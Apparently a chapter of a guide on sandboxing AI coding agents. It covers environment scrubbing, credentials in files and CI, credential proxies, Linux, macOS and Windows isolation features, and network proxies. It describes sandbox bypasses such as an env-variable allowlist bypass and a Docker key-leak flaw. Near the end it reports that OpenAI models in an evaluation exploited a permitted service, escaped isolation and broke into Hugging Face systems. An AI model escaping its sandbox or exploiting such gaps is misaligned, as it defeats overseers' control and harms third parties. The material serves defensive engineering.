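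When test results differ between machines, the cause is often an environment variable that someone set and forgot. A developer may have set PYTHONPATH months ago to try out a local copy of a library, so the agent's tests pass on that machine and fail on the build server. The agent may then spend several rounds trying to fix code that was already correct.

An attacker can exploit the same gap. In *Cursor Allowlist Bypass (CVE-2026-22708)*, danusminimus reported that altered environment variables could make approved commands run other code in Cursor, an AI code editor. Cursor's maker fixed the flaw in version 2.3 in January 2026. Approving a command is therefore not enough unless the harness also controls the environment in which the command runs.

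The harness should set the environment variables itself each time it starts a command. Cleaning them once at startup isn't enough if all commands share one shell session, because a change one command makes to them carries over to the next. Starting each command in a new process with a newly built environment prevents this. The harness should also refuse environment variables in the model's requests, or accept only a few harmless names.

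A shell line can also set variables with an assignment before the program's name. According to OpenAI, Codex doesn't split a line that contains such an assignment, so a rule that allows pytest doesn't match. The user may then get a prompt for a harmless setting, but that is better than approving a test run when the assignment has changed what it does.

Some projects need one of these variables. A large JavaScript test suite, for instance, may need NODE_OPTIONS to raise a memory limit. The operator can set that exact value in the harness's configuration, outside the repository. Copying the value from the developer's shell would bring back the original problem.

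The harness also has to protect itself, because it may start helper programs before any sandbox applies, and a library loaded through `LD_PRELOAD` would run inside them. In a change that added support for FreeBSD and OpenBSD, OpenAI made Codex clear every environment variable whose name begins with `LD_` before its main program starts.

Fixing these variables does little against hostile test code, because pytest runs that code anyway, and the code can then change the variables of its own process and of any process it starts. It helps more with commands that run trusted programs on untrusted files, such as a search or a line count, because the environment may be the main remaining way to change which code runs.

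### Checking what the process received

An environment policy can select the right variables and still leave others available to the process if the launch code doesn't remove them. In the first version of Codex's policy, the list of permitted variables was correct, but the launch code set them one at a time and left any others from the parent process in place. According to a comment in the code, clearing the environment first, the more obvious method, had caused a permission error in the Linux sandbox.

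The reliable test is to start a process through the same function that starts pytest and have it print the names it received:

```python
["/usr/bin/python3", "-c", "import os; print(sorted(os.environ))"]
```

This prints no values, so the output can safely go into a log. A harness's test suite can add a variable with a made-up value to the harness's environment and check that the child process doesn't list it. The list may include a few unexpected but harmless names. Python sometimes adds `LC_CTYPE` when it starts, and Bolin's version of Codex added `CODEX_SANDBOX_NETWORK_DISABLED` when a command had no network access.

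If a removed variable reappears, a login shell's startup files are a likely cause. Codex allows login shells by default. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, setting `allow_login_shell` to false makes Codex reject requests for a login shell and use a non-login shell when the request doesn't specify. The option `experimental_use_profile`, which runs commands through the user's shell profile, is off by default and should stay off because the profile can also restore removed variables. Running pytest directly from an argument list avoids the startup files.

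A trusted repository can presumably also loosen the policy or supply its own variables. Codex reads a project's configuration file once the user trusts the project, and the file nearest the working directory takes precedence. OpenAI lists several settings that Codex ignores in such files, including those that redirect credentials, but `shell_environment_policy` isn't among them. Vaughan describes an administrator's file, `requirements.toml`, that can enforce a minimum policy on every developer's machine.

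A team should repeat the check after upgrading the harness, because a changed default produces no error. When Codex turned its name filter off by default, a configuration file that didn't mention the filter remained valid, and the tests would still have passed with the API key in their environment.

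## Credentials that remain within reach of a test process

A secret is within reach of a test process if the process can read it, or can use it without reading it. Scrubbing the environment removes only the copy held in environment variables. A developer who sets DATABASE_URL in a shell has often stored the same URL in a file, and pytest runs with that developer's permissions, so it can read that file.

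If hostile code reads a cloud key, whoever receives the key can log in from any machine until someone revokes it. Code that can use a key without reading it is more limited. The usual example is the SSH agent, the background program behind SSH_AUTH_SOCK, which signs login requests with the developer's keys. Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in microVMs, forwards the SSH agent's socket into the virtual machine so that `git push` works, according to @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる*, a Japanese account of a Docker blog post. Code inside can't copy the keys, but it can use them while it runs. Docker's network policy restricts this use by allowing SSH to connect only to addresses and ports named in a rule. Within those limits, the code can still do lasting damage, such as publishing a bad commit under the developer's name.

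### Where secrets remain

Malicious packages look for credentials in predictable places. According to Docker, the s1ngularity campaign spread through npm and then searched for `.env` files, SSH private keys, cloud configuration, npm and GitHub tokens, and cryptocurrency wallets. The table also covers secrets that a process can reach without opening a file.

| Where the secret remains | What puts it out of reach |
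|---|---|
| `.env` files in the repository | Testing a copy of the repository that leaves them out |
| Files in the home directory, such as `~/.aws/credentials`, `~/.npmrc` and the keys in `~/.ssh` | A separate user, or a sandbox that shows an empty home directory |
| The SSH agent's socket | A separate user, or a sandbox that blocks the socket |
| The keychain, where the operating system stores passwords | A separate user with no access to the developer's keychain |
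| The cloud metadata service, a network address where a cloud machine collects its own login | A network rule that blocks the address, or a machine with no cloud permissions |
| Other processes of the same user | A separate user, or a private view of processes |
| Git history, agent settings and saved conversations | Revoking the secret, and testing a copy without these files |

Running tests as a separate user blocks several of these routes. The operator creates an account, say `testrunner`, with its own home directory and no keys, and the harness starts pytest under that account. Python's `subprocess.run` has a `user` argument for this, though the harness needs extra privileges to switch accounts. The kernel then stops pytest from opening the developer's private files or inspecting the developer's processes. The separate account doesn't protect files that every user may read, which often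 include `.env`, or restrict access to the metadata service, which responds to any process that can connect to it.

The harness is one of the "other processes" in the table. Linux keeps a record of the environment that each process started with, and normally lets the same user's other processes read it. Deleting the model key with `os.environ.pop`, as in the earlier example, doesn't change that record. If pytest runs as the same user and can see the harness, a scrubbed environment hides the key from careless code, but hostile code can still read it from the harness's record.

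Removing a variable can also make a program look for the value elsewhere. Amazon's client libraries try several sources in turn, including environment variables, files in the home directory and the metadata service, so a test run without AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY may use different credentials, possibly with more permissions. Many libraries that load `.env` files set missing variables but don't overwrite existing ones. They can set a removed DATABASE_URL to the live database's address, but would keep a value that points to a test database. Giving harmless values to the variables that the project's code looks for is therefore safer than removing them.

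Files written for agents are a newer place to find credentials. Endor Labs, a security company, warns that the configuration files connecting agents to outside tools often hold API keys in plain text. Radware's *The New .env* describes secrets in instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`. The harness reads these instruction files at the start of every session, so any password in them reaches the model before any test runs.

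Running the tests in an exported copy of the repository avoids several of these problems. `git archive` exports the tracked files of one commit, without the history or ignored files such as a typical `.env`. The harness has to commit the agent's changes to a temporary branch first, and secrets in tracked files will still be in the copy.

### Passwords in saved approvals

The rules that Claude Code saves when a user chooses not to be asked again go into `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder. Some of these rules are patterns. Others record the exact command, including any password in it:

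```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Bash(pytest tests/test_parser.py *)",
      "Bash(PGPASSWORD=example-only psql -h db.example.com -c \"SELECT 1\")"
    ]
  }
}
```

A developer might leave the second rule behind after letting the agent check a database connection. The password is then in a file inside the repository, where a sandbox usually lets pytest read everything. Neither an empty home directory nor a scrubbed environment prevents pytest from reading it.

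The security company Apiiro searched GitHub from November 1 to 3, 2026 and found 104,185 public copies of such files in 103,617 repositories, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. Of these, 1,122 (1.1%) contained at least one secret, with 1,379 distinct secrets among them. Adding older versions of the files, settings files that teams share on purpose and saved agent conversations brought the total to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. The secrets in the current files included 379 database passwords, 43 SSH logins for public servers and 23 AWS keys.

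Apiiro counted a string as a secret if it either had a known provider's key format or was a password next to a public host name, and an AI reviewer agreed. *SecBlog Weekly 011* (Reed, 2026) notes that Apiiro didn't test whether any of the secrets worked, though one organization it notified confirmed that its key did. GitGuardian, another security company, did test the credentials it found. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that GitGuardian counted 31,088 distinct credentials uploaded between January 2025 and November 7, 2026, of which 5,343 worked when detected. This total is much larger than Apiiro's partly because it covers everything uploaded over 22 months, including files their owners have since deleted. The monthly number fell from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October, and GitGuardian doesn't know why.

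Claude Code tries to keep the file private by adding it to the developer's personal list of files for Git to ignore. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* quotes Apiiro as saying that this list doesn't cover a clone on another machine or a file that someone has already committed. GitGuardian checked about 3,000 cases and found every secret in a rule of exactly the form that the permission prompt writes. Claude was also a co-author of the commit that changed the file in 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced. These findings point against the argument by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, that the exposed files must have been created and committed by hand.

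Secret scanners catch only some of these leaks, because a database password in a command can look like an ordinary word. Two popular scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, flagged 564 and 643 of the 1,122 files respectively, and 215 files were missed by both. Keeping the password out of the command is better. Apiiro recommends referring to secrets through environment variables and approving patterns instead of literal commands. With a scrubbed environment, the harness has to supply the variable to the one command that needs it, and the user should approve that command each time.

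If a password has already reached a public repository, the owner should replace it before cleaning up, since deleting the file that contains it leaves copies in the history and in other people's clones. Adding the file to the project's own `.gitignore` protects future clones. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* describes a server rule that rejects any push adding a file with that name. The rule doesn't check changes to a file that Git already tracks, so existing copies must be removed first.

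### Continuous integration

Continuous integration (CI) services build and test each proposed change on a server called a runner. These services often deploy the finished software too, so their runners can hold more valuable secrets than a laptop. Depending on the workflow, a GitHub runner may receive a token for the repository, cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages, and keys for other companies' services (Microsoft, 2026). It may also receive issues, comments and pull requests written by strangers.

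When a GitHub pull request comes from a fork, an outsider's copy of the repository, the ordinary test workflow runs without the project's secrets and with a read-only token. But a workflow triggered by a new issue or comment can use the secrets, and on a public project anyone can usually post either. Teams often start agents this way, for example to sort bug reports or attempt a fix.

Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports that Elad Meged of Novee Security tested Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's agents in automated workflows. He found that all three harnesses carried too much trust from one stage to the next, which exposed secrets in Anthropic's case. The article says that Anthropic patched each finding and Google revised its trust model.

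Microsoft recommends that an AI workflow never combine untrusted input, access to secrets, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. A workflow that fixes bugs from public reports seems to need all three, but a team can divide it into two jobs:

1. The first job reads the bug report, lets the agent edit the code and runs the tests. It has a read-only copy token for the repository, or none if the project is public, and no deployment secrets. Its output is a patch and a test report, both saved as plain files.
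2. The second job starts on a fresh runner and has a token that can open a pull request. A short fixed program checks the size of the patch and the files it changes, then submits it. This job runs no model, installs no packages and executes nothing from the patch.
3. A person reviews the pull request. Deployment secrets become available only to a later workflow, after the merge.

The second job still handles an untrusted patch while holding a token. This is acceptable because a fixed program treats the patch as data, so no model reads its text and none of its code runs. That protection is lost if someone later adds a step that runs code from the patched repository, such as its formatter, before submitting. Opening the pull request can also start other workflows that run the new code, and those must not have secrets either.

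Shared storage can connect the jobs in less obvious ways. If the first job writes to a cache of downloaded packages and the deployment workflow reads the same cache, hostile code may still reach the deployment secrets. Meged advises teams to trace everything the agent can influence to the later stages that use it with different privileges. Separate caches slow builds somewhat but make that check much shorter.

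The first job needs access to a model. A proxy outside the runner can supply it without revealing the key. A simpler option is to give this workflow its own key with a low spending limit. A leak then costs little, and the team can revoke the key without stopping anything else. Microsoft also recommends using a separate key for each environment and workflow, and setting up alerts for when a key is used from a new address or with unusual traffic.

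### Tests that need a login

Some tests need credentials. Suppose the parser project has a test that stores prices in PostgreSQL and another that downloads prices from a commercial feed. The developer's own logins would work for both, but there are safer choices.

A fake service removes the need for a real secret. For the database test, the harness can start an empty PostgreSQL server for each run and give the test its address and a made-up password. That password can appear in logs without harm, because the server contains only test data and disappears afterward. For the price feed, a small local program can return fixed responses, which also makes the test faster and lets it run without a network. But the fake won't change when the real feed does, so the test may keep passing after the parser breaks in production. Developers often create the responses by recording real ones, and should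 check the recordings before committing them, because they can include the login from the original request.

A throwaway account lets the test use the real service. The provider may offer test accounts, or the team can open a second account with no customer data and a small spending limit. The account should share nothing with production, including its password. The main drawback is that several agents running at once can use up the account's quota or change each other's data, which makes tests fail at random.

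Some tests need a real account, for instance to read sample files from the company's cloud storage. The harness can request a short-lived token for these tests just before the run. Amazon's token service can issue one that lasts as little as 15 minutes and only allows reading one folder. Hostile code can still copy the token and use it elsewhere until it expires. The narrow permissions matter more than the short lifetime, because someone can download a folder of confidential files in far less than 15 minutes.

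The credential that creates these tokens is more powerful than any of them and has to stay outside the sandbox. Many CI services avoid storing one by giving the job a signed statement of its identity, which the cloud provider exchanges for a temporary login. An early step can make the exchange and pass only the login to pytest, but if the tests can still request new statements, they can obtain a login too.

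For most projects, fake services are best for the tests an agent reruns after every edit. A smaller set of tests can run against the real service once before the merge, on code that a person has read. This catches changes in the feed without giving its login to every intermediate version of `parser.py`.

### One request through a credential proxy

A credential proxy lets a process use a secret without being able to read it. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, receives requests from inside, and adds the secret to those that it permits. Claude Code on the web, which runs sessions on Anthropic's servers, handles Git this way. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the design, and a push of the finished parser fix would proceed as follows:

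1. The agent runs `git push` inside the sandbox. Git sends the request to Anthropic's proxy instead of GitHub.
2. Git logs in to the proxy with a credential created for this purpose, which has limited scope. The user's GitHub token isn't in the sandbox.
3. The proxy verifies the credential and examines the request. It checks the repository, for example, and whether the push goes to the branch configured for the session.
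4. If the request passes, the proxy attaches the real GitHub token and sends it on. A push to another branch stops here.

Code in the sandbox can read the limited credential and use it as the coding agent does. A malicious dependency could therefore push a bad commit to the session's branch, so the project still needs a review before merging. But the dependency can't push directly to the main branch or open the user's other repositories, and it has no GitHub token to leak. The Git proxy is as convenient as the forwarded SSH agent but grants much less authority, because it checks each Git operation, while the SSH agent signs a login with no information about what the client will do afterward.

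That check depends on the proxy understanding the protocol. A general web proxy that adds a key to every request for an allowed host would hide the key but allow any use of it, including expensive or destructive ones. For the price feed, a few rules are enough:

```python
BINDINGS = {
    "price-feed": {
        "host": "feed.example.com",
        "methods": {"GET"},
        "secret": "price-feed-key",
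    },
}

def credential_for(service, host, method):
    binding = BINDINGS.get(service)
    if binding is None or host != binding["host"]:
        raise PermissionError("destination not approved")
    if method not in binding["methods"]:
        raise PermissionError("method not approved")
    return read_secret(binding["secret"])
```

The proxy calls this function for every request, just before it adds the key. `read_secret` fetches the value from a store the sandbox can't open, and `host` must be the server the proxy will actually contact. The proxy must also verify that server's certificate and run the check again if the server redirects the request to another address. The table of bindings belongs outside the repository, since anyone who can edit the table can decide where the key goes.

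Web services suit this approach because the key is usually sent in a single header. Databases are harder. A PostgreSQL login often takes several messages, so the proxy has to log in itself and then relay the queries. A database account with few permissions is a better way to limit those queries than the proxy. If the test doesn't need a particular database, an empty server with a made-up password is less work.

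### Keeping a key bound to its destination

A proxy keeps the secrets in one place, so an error in its rules can expose a key even when nothing escapes the sandbox. Docker Sandboxes uses such a proxy for API keys. Faisal (2026) explains in *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Let Malicious AI Agent Kits Steal Developers' API Keys* that the developer stores the key on the host, the agent sends a placeholder, and Docker's software outside the virtual machine substitutes the real key when the destination is approved.

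Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* discloses a flaw that could let an update to a third-party agent kit (a packaged agent configuration) make the proxy send a real key to an unapproved server. Endor Labs researcher Peyton Kennedy found the flaw, which affected 13 services, including Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub. It was present from version 0.43.0 until Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0 on November 30, 2026. According to PCQuest, Kennedy demonstrated the flaw with a test credential, and the published findings don't confirm widespread exploitation.

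Docker recorded the approved destinations but didn't check them again on later runs, according to SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026). An approval to use an Anthropic key, for instance, makes sense only together with the address that will receive it. The new version enforces this by applying the approved destinations separately to API keys and to OAuth logins (which use a token issued after the user signs in), and by treating a stored approval with no destination as missing, according to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞*, a Chinese news report. Without that last rule, an old, incomplete record could be treated after an upgrade as permission to send the key anywhere.

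The logs made the problem harder to notice because they showed an allowed connection without recording that the proxy had added a key to it. For each credential it uses, a proxy should log the name, the destination and the configuration that requested the credential, but never the credential's value. Users of the affected versions should upgrade, review the approvals they gave to third-party kits, and replace any key that may have gone to the wrong server. Giving a key narrow permissions limits the damage here too, because once the key has left the proxy, only the permissions set by its provider restrict what the recipient can do with it.

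## Restricting files, processes and network with operating-system features

Command rules, pinned runner options and a scrubbed environment all take effect before pytest loads any project code. Once `test_parser.py` is running, the operating system has to enforce any limits. Each time the test opens a file or a connection, it makes a system call (a request to the kernel), and a sandbox makes the kernel refuse some of these requests. Anthropic describes the goal as a hard limit on what an agent can reach, whether the risk comes from a user, an attacker or a model that finds a "creative" path.

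### What the kernel checks

Linux has several features for restricting files, processes and network access, and a sandbox usually combines a few of them. Four of these features are namespaces, which each give a process its own view of one kind of resource. macOS and Windows have their own mechanisms.

| Feature | What the kernel checks | Question it answers for the parser test |
|---|---|---|
| Mount namespace | A path, against the process's own list of mounted file systems | Which files can pytest find? |
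| User namespace | The process's identity and privileges, which can differ inside and outside | What can pytest's launcher set up without an administrator? |
| Process namespace | Whether another process belongs to the same view | Which processes can pytest see and stop? |
| Network namespace | The process's own network interfaces and routes | Does pytest have any connection to the network? |
| Landlock (Linux) | A path and the kind of access, against rules the process has accepted | What can pytest do with each file? |
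| seccomp (Linux) | The number and simple arguments of a system call | Which requests can pytest make at all? |
| Seatbelt (macOS) | An operation and its target, against a profile | Which files, connections and services can pytest use? |
| Restricted token (Windows) | The user's permissions, then a second list of identities | Where can pytest write? |

A user namespace lets an ordinary account create the other three. Inside it, the launcher can have administrator privileges, but the kernel still treats it as the developer when it accesses files from outside the namespace. Some Linux distributions restrict this feature because it exposes more of the kernel to ordinary users. According to Anthropic, the default policy on Ubuntu 24.04 and later stops bubblewrap from using it until an administrator adds a security profile.

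Bubblewrap is a small command-line tool, `bwrap`, that sets up namespaces and then starts a program inside them. Since it accepts an argument list, a harness can put it in front of the pytest command:

```python
command = [
    "/usr/bin/bwrap",
    "--unshare-user", "--unshare-pid", "--unshare-net",
    "--ro-bind", "/", "/",
    "--dev", "/dev", "--proc", "/proc",
    "--tmpfs", "/tmp", "--tmpfs", "/run", "--tmpfs", "/home",
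    "--bind", "/srv/parser", "/srv/parser",
    "--ro-bind", "/srv/parser/.git", "/srv/parser/.git",
    "--chdir", "/srv/parser",
    "--new-session", "--die-with-parent",
    "/srv/venvs/parser/bin/pytest", "tests/test_parser.py", "-q",
]
```

Bubblewrap applies the file options in order. The first `--ro-bind` makes the whole disk visible but read-only. The `--tmpfs` options then cover `/tmp`, `/run` and `/home` with empty in-memory folders, which hides the developer's key files and the usual locations of the SSH agent's socket. The next option makes the repository writable again, and the option that keeps `.git` read-only has to come after it. With a new process namespace and a fresh `/proc`, the directory where Linux lists processes, pytest can't find the harness's process or read the environment the harness started with.

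Landlock restricts what a process may do with files, but doesn't change which files it sees. A process gives the kernel a list of rules, each naming a path and the kinds of access allowed there. The kernel applies these rules on top of the ordinary file permissions, and the process can tighten them but not remove them. Within a single set, a rule can add to the access another rule allows but can't reduce it, so one set can't make the repository writable and keep the `.git` folder inside it read-only. Bubblewrap can do this with one more mount.

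A seccomp filter can stop a process from creating certain kinds of network socket, but it can't distinguish one file from another, because it can read only the system call's number and simple arguments, and the path is in the program's memory. On Linux, Codex uses seccomp with bubblewrap. On macOS, it starts each command through `sandbox-exec` with a Seatbelt profile, a set of rules that matches the user's chosen sandbox mode.

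Child processes inherit all these limits. If pytest starts a shell, a compiler or a background server, that process can access only the same files and has no network access. But the limits don't apply to a program outside the sandbox that carries out a request from inside it. The Docker service, for example, accepts requests through a socket and carries them out with its own privileges, so Anthropic warns that allowing a sandboxed command to use that socket effectively gives it access to the host. Claude Code's macOS sandbox blocks Apple Events, which let one application control another, for a similar reason.

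### One launch in order

Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, trained a model to work through a command line and needed a safe way to run whatever it wrote. Their sandbox combines user and network namespaces with Landlock, and it needs neither Docker nor any change to mounts. For the parser project, the working directory W would be `/srv/parser`, and the set R of readable system paths would include `/usr` and `/srv/venvs/parser`. A launch proceeds as follows:

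1. A filter reads the command and rejects recursive deletions and fork bombs, which start copies of themselves until the machine stalls.
2. The launcher starts the command through `unshare`, a Linux tool that places it in a new user namespace and a new network namespace. It also connects the command's input to `/dev/null`, so that a program waiting for a typed answer doesn't hang.
3. The new process sets a flag called "no new privileges". After that, it can't gain power by starting a program such as `sudo`.
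4. It asks the kernel which version of Landlock it supports and installs the rules. They allow reading, listing and executing in R, and also writing, creating and removing in W.
5. It changes to the working directory.
6. It runs the command with `/bin/bash -lc`.
7. Meanwhile, the parent process collects the output. If the time limit expires, it kills the whole session, including background jobs.

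The command starts only after the rules are in place, so no model-written code ever runs without them. Su and Wen state the result as four guarantees for the process and all its descendants, which they call P:

`writes(P) ⊆ W`

`reads(P) ⊆ W ∪ R`

`net(P) = ∅`

`time(P) ≤ T`

In words, P writes only in the working directory, reads only there and in the listed system paths, contacts nothing over the network and stops by time T. Su and Wen set T to ten seconds in their experiments. Applied to the parser test, the rules have these effects:

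| What code in the test tries to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Import `parser.py` or write to `.pytest_cache` | Works |
| Load a package from `/srv/venvs/parser` | Works, but the package can't be changed |
| Read `~/.aws/credentials` | Fails |
| Delete the developer's home directory | Fails |
| Empty the tables of the live database on another server | Fails, because there is no connection |
| Read a `.env` file in the repository | Works |
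| Delete uncommitted work in the repository | Works |
| Read PGPASSWORD from its own environment | Works, unless the harness removed it |

The first step is the weakest because, like any command gate, it checks only the text of the command. The later steps don't depend on that text. Step 6 uses a login shell, which suits an agent that writes shell commands, but a harness with a narrow test tool could instead start pytest from its argument list without a shell.

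The design's best feature is its short list of readable paths, because test code can't read a file unless someone has listed its folder. The list was easier to write for the standard training tasks, which had a median of three files each, than it would be on a developer's laptop, where a real project may need compilers, shared caches and libraries from many places. On a laptop, a process namespace would also be worth adding, since it would stop test code from interfering with the developer's other programs.

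### Restricted tokens on Windows

In September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows, so users had to approve nearly every command or let all of them run unchecked. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes how OpenAI built one. Windows gives each process a token that records the process's identity and privileges. When the token is write-restricted, Windows allows a write only if both the user and at least one identity on a second list in the token have permission.

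For this second check, Codex creates an artificial identity called `sandbox-write`. It grants that identity write access to the workspace but denies it access to `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` inside the workspace. When pytest changes `parser.py`, both checks pass. When it tries to change a file in the developer's Documents folder, the first check passes because the developer has permission, but the second normally fails.

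Network access was harder to restrict, because a Windows Firewall rule can't refer to an artificial identity in a token. OpenAI's first version set proxy variables to a dead address and put fake versions of the SSH tools ahead of the real ones. This stopped many ordinary tools, but Wiesen calls it only advisory, since a program can ignore the variables and open its own connection. The current version creates two Windows accounts and runs each command under one of them. The firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from one of these, the offline account. The setup needs administrator rights, and a fallback mode that works without them still has the weaker network protection.

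Running tests under a separate account would normally also keep them out of the developer's personal folder. But OpenAI deliberately had its setup program grant the new accounts read access to that folder, because Codex is supposed to be able to read whatever the developer can.

OpenAI also considered Windows integrity levels, which prevent a low-level process from writing to files with a higher level. It rejected them because marking a workspace as low lets every low-level process on the machine write to it, not just Codex. Gemini CLI does use integrity levels. According to Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, the changed levels remain on the files after the session ends unless the user resets them by hand.

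### The defaults in three agents

The table compares the local defaults of three command-line agents. The Codex column is based on documentation from May 2026, and the Gemini CLI column on documentation from August 2026. The Claude Code column shows the settings that apply once the user turns on the sandbox.

| | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI on macOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on without being asked for? | Yes | No | No |
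| Where can a command write? | The workspace and temporary folders | The working directory, one temporary folder and any folders the user has added | The project directory |
| What can it read? | Almost everything the user can | Almost everything the user can | Most files |
| Which project folders stay protected? | `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` | `.git/hooks`, `.git/config`, and the settings of Claude Code and common editors | None listed |
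| Can it use the network? | No | Only through a proxy, whose list of permitted domains starts empty | Yes |

Codex has the safest defaults. In a folder without version control, where a bad edit is harder to undo, it recommends a read-only mode. Claude Code is nearly as safe once a user runs `/sandbox`, except on native Windows, where it has no sandbox and Anthropic advises running it in WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment. Gemini CLI's sandbox has to be turned on with a flag, an environment variable or a setting. Its default macOS profile protects well against a test that deletes the wrong folder, but hostile code can still read the developer's keys and send them anywhere. The `strict-proxied` profile also restricts reading and sends network traffic through a proxy. On Linux, Gemini CLI's sandboxing methods use containers.

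The protected folders matter because a sandboxed process could otherwise write files there that an unsandboxed process later runs or loads. For example, Git automatically runs the scripts in `.git/hooks` when the developer commits, and the harness loads its own settings the next time it starts. Codex makes the entire `.git` folder read-only, so even an ordinary commit has to run outside the sandbox. Claude Code protects only the parts of the folder that can make Git run other programs. This allows commits inside the sandbox, but Claude Code's developers have to know all those parts. Claude Code also has to protect files that don't exist yet. On Linux, it puts an empty read-only file in place of each missing one while a command runs.

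No such list can cover the source code. OpenAI's *Permissions* advises treating changes to scripts and build steps as sensitive, because another person or tool may run them later without the sandbox. The same applies to `parser.py`, since a developer who lets the agent test the parser in a sandbox and then runs pytest in an ordinary terminal gives the new code full access. It is safer to use the sandbox for those runs too, at least until someone has read the changes.

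The agents also differ in what they do when the sandbox doesn't work. Codex refuses to run a command if macOS can't enforce the policy the user has selected. Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if a required package, such as bubblewrap, is missing, unless the user has set `failIfUnavailable`, which makes it exit instead. Teams that rely on Claude Code's sandbox should set this option, because otherwise commands will run unsandboxed on a new laptop that doesn't have bubblewrap.

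### The 84% figure

In October 2025, Anthropic reported the 84% drop in permission prompts mentioned earlier, based on its internal use of sandboxing.

The company counted prompts but did not report the number of users or sessions, the time period or the tasks, and its engineers may not work like other developers. It also did not report how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped, so the figure is evidence about convenience, and is evidence about safety only to the extent that fewer prompts reduce approval fatigue.

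The reduction in prompts comes from Claude Code's auto-allow sandbox mode, which runs most sandboxed commands without asking. The regular sandbox mode applies the same file and network limits but asks for approval as it would without a sandbox, so a team that chooses it shouldn't expect many fewer prompts.

Deny rules and specific ask rules still apply in auto-allow mode. A command that begins by setting a variable, such as `FOO=bar npm test`, also goes through the usual permission check because the variable may change which program runs. An allow rule can prevent repeated prompts for that command, which stays in the sandbox with or without the rule.

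### No network, or a list of domains

Giving the test no network access is the simplest limit and the easiest to check. A new network namespace has no route to any other machine, so there are no addresses to list or rules to get wrong. This is enough for the parser test, and it also protects the live database from the test that empties its tables.

Tests can still use local services they start themselves. On Linux, a sandboxed command in Claude Code has its own `localhost`. Pytest can start a temporary PostgreSQL server and connect to it there, but can't reach a server already running on the developer's machine. On macOS, sandboxed commands share the machine's `localhost`, and the setting that permits local connections opens every port on it, including those of databases and debugging tools that may not require a password.

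When a test does need an outside server, a proxy can admit only listed domains. Suppose the test of the price feed connects to `feed.example.com` in Claude Code's sandbox on Linux:

1. The test's web library reads the proxy's address from an environment variable and asks it for a connection to `feed.example.com`.
2. A relay carries the request out of the network namespace to the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox.
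3. The proxy compares the name with the denied and allowed domains. If it finds the name on neither list, Claude Code normally asks the user, or refuses if the user has chosen a strict list.
4. The proxy looks up the server's address. If the name leads only to a local address, such as the cloud metadata service, it refuses.
5. It opens the connection and passes the encrypted data in both directions without reading it.

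On Linux, the namespace enforces use of the proxy, because a program that ignores the proxy variables has no network and fails. OpenAI's first Windows design relied on the environment variable alone, so a program that ignored it could connect directly. A harness that builds a minimal environment for pytest must include the proxy variables, or the test can't find the proxy.

Codex has an optional proxy of this kind, with its own setting. If a user turns on network access but not the proxy, commands have unrestricted network access. Turning on only the proxy has no effect, because the network stays off. In the proxy's domain list, `*.example.com` covers subdomains but not `example.com`, `**.example.com` covers both, and deny rules always override allow rules. OpenAI describes its check of the IP addresses a domain name resolves to as best-effort, and recommends adding lower-level controls if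 an attacker may control DNS lookups.

In Claude Code's auto mode, the model can list the hosts that a command needs, and a second model reviews the list together with the command. If the second model approves, the proxy allows access to those hosts for that command only. Downloading a package from a registry therefore doesn't leave the registry open to the next test run.

A domain list controls where data goes, but not what the data contains or who receives it. OpenAI notes that its domain rules don't establish whether a permitted destination is trustworthy. Developers have legitimate reasons to download code from `github.com`, for example, but anyone can open an account there, so hostile code could use the same permission to send the developer's keys to a stranger. Anthropic warns that code may be able to reach hosts outside the list, because its proxy relies on the hostname the client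 supplies and doesn't normally decrypt the traffic. A custom proxy that decrypts traffic can check the content, but it also has access to every password that passes through.

A permitted service can itself have flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an isolated evaluation exploited a flaw in the only network service they were allowed to use, reached the internet and broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems (OpenAI, 2026; Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI then reported the flaw to the service's vendor and tightened its infrastructure controls.

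Those models were far more capable attackers than a typical malicious package, and OpenAI had reduced their usual refusals for the test. But an ordinary setup can have the same weakness. A package proxy or web gateway that accepts requests from a sandbox is part of that sandbox's boundary, so it needs quick security updates and as little access to other systems as possible. For test runs, it is often easier to remove the need for it. Codex cloud, for example, downloads dependencies in a setup phase with network access and then, by default, runs the agent offline.

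### Readable secrets and tools outside the sandbox

With the usual defaults, a parser test can read `~/.aws/credentials` but can't change it. Blocking the network prevents the test from sending the credentials directly to an attacker. Anthropic argues that a network limit alone isn't enough, because an agent that can write anywhere could change the system to get a connection.

Limits on writing and network access don't stop a test from leaking a key it can read. If the test prints the key, the harness, which the sandbox doesn't control, sends it to the model. The test can also copy the key into a file in the repository, which someone may later commit. It is therefore worth making secrets unreadable even when the test has no network access.

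Broad reading is the default mainly because development tools need files from so many places. Codex has a newer configuration format, still in beta, that can reverse the default. A profile for the parser project could look like this:

```toml
default_permissions = "parser-tests"

[permissions.parser-tests]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.parser-tests.filesystem]
glob_scan_max_depth = 3
":root" = "deny"
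":minimal" = "read"
"/srv/venvs/parser" = "read"

[permissions.parser-tests.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"**/*.env" = "deny"
```

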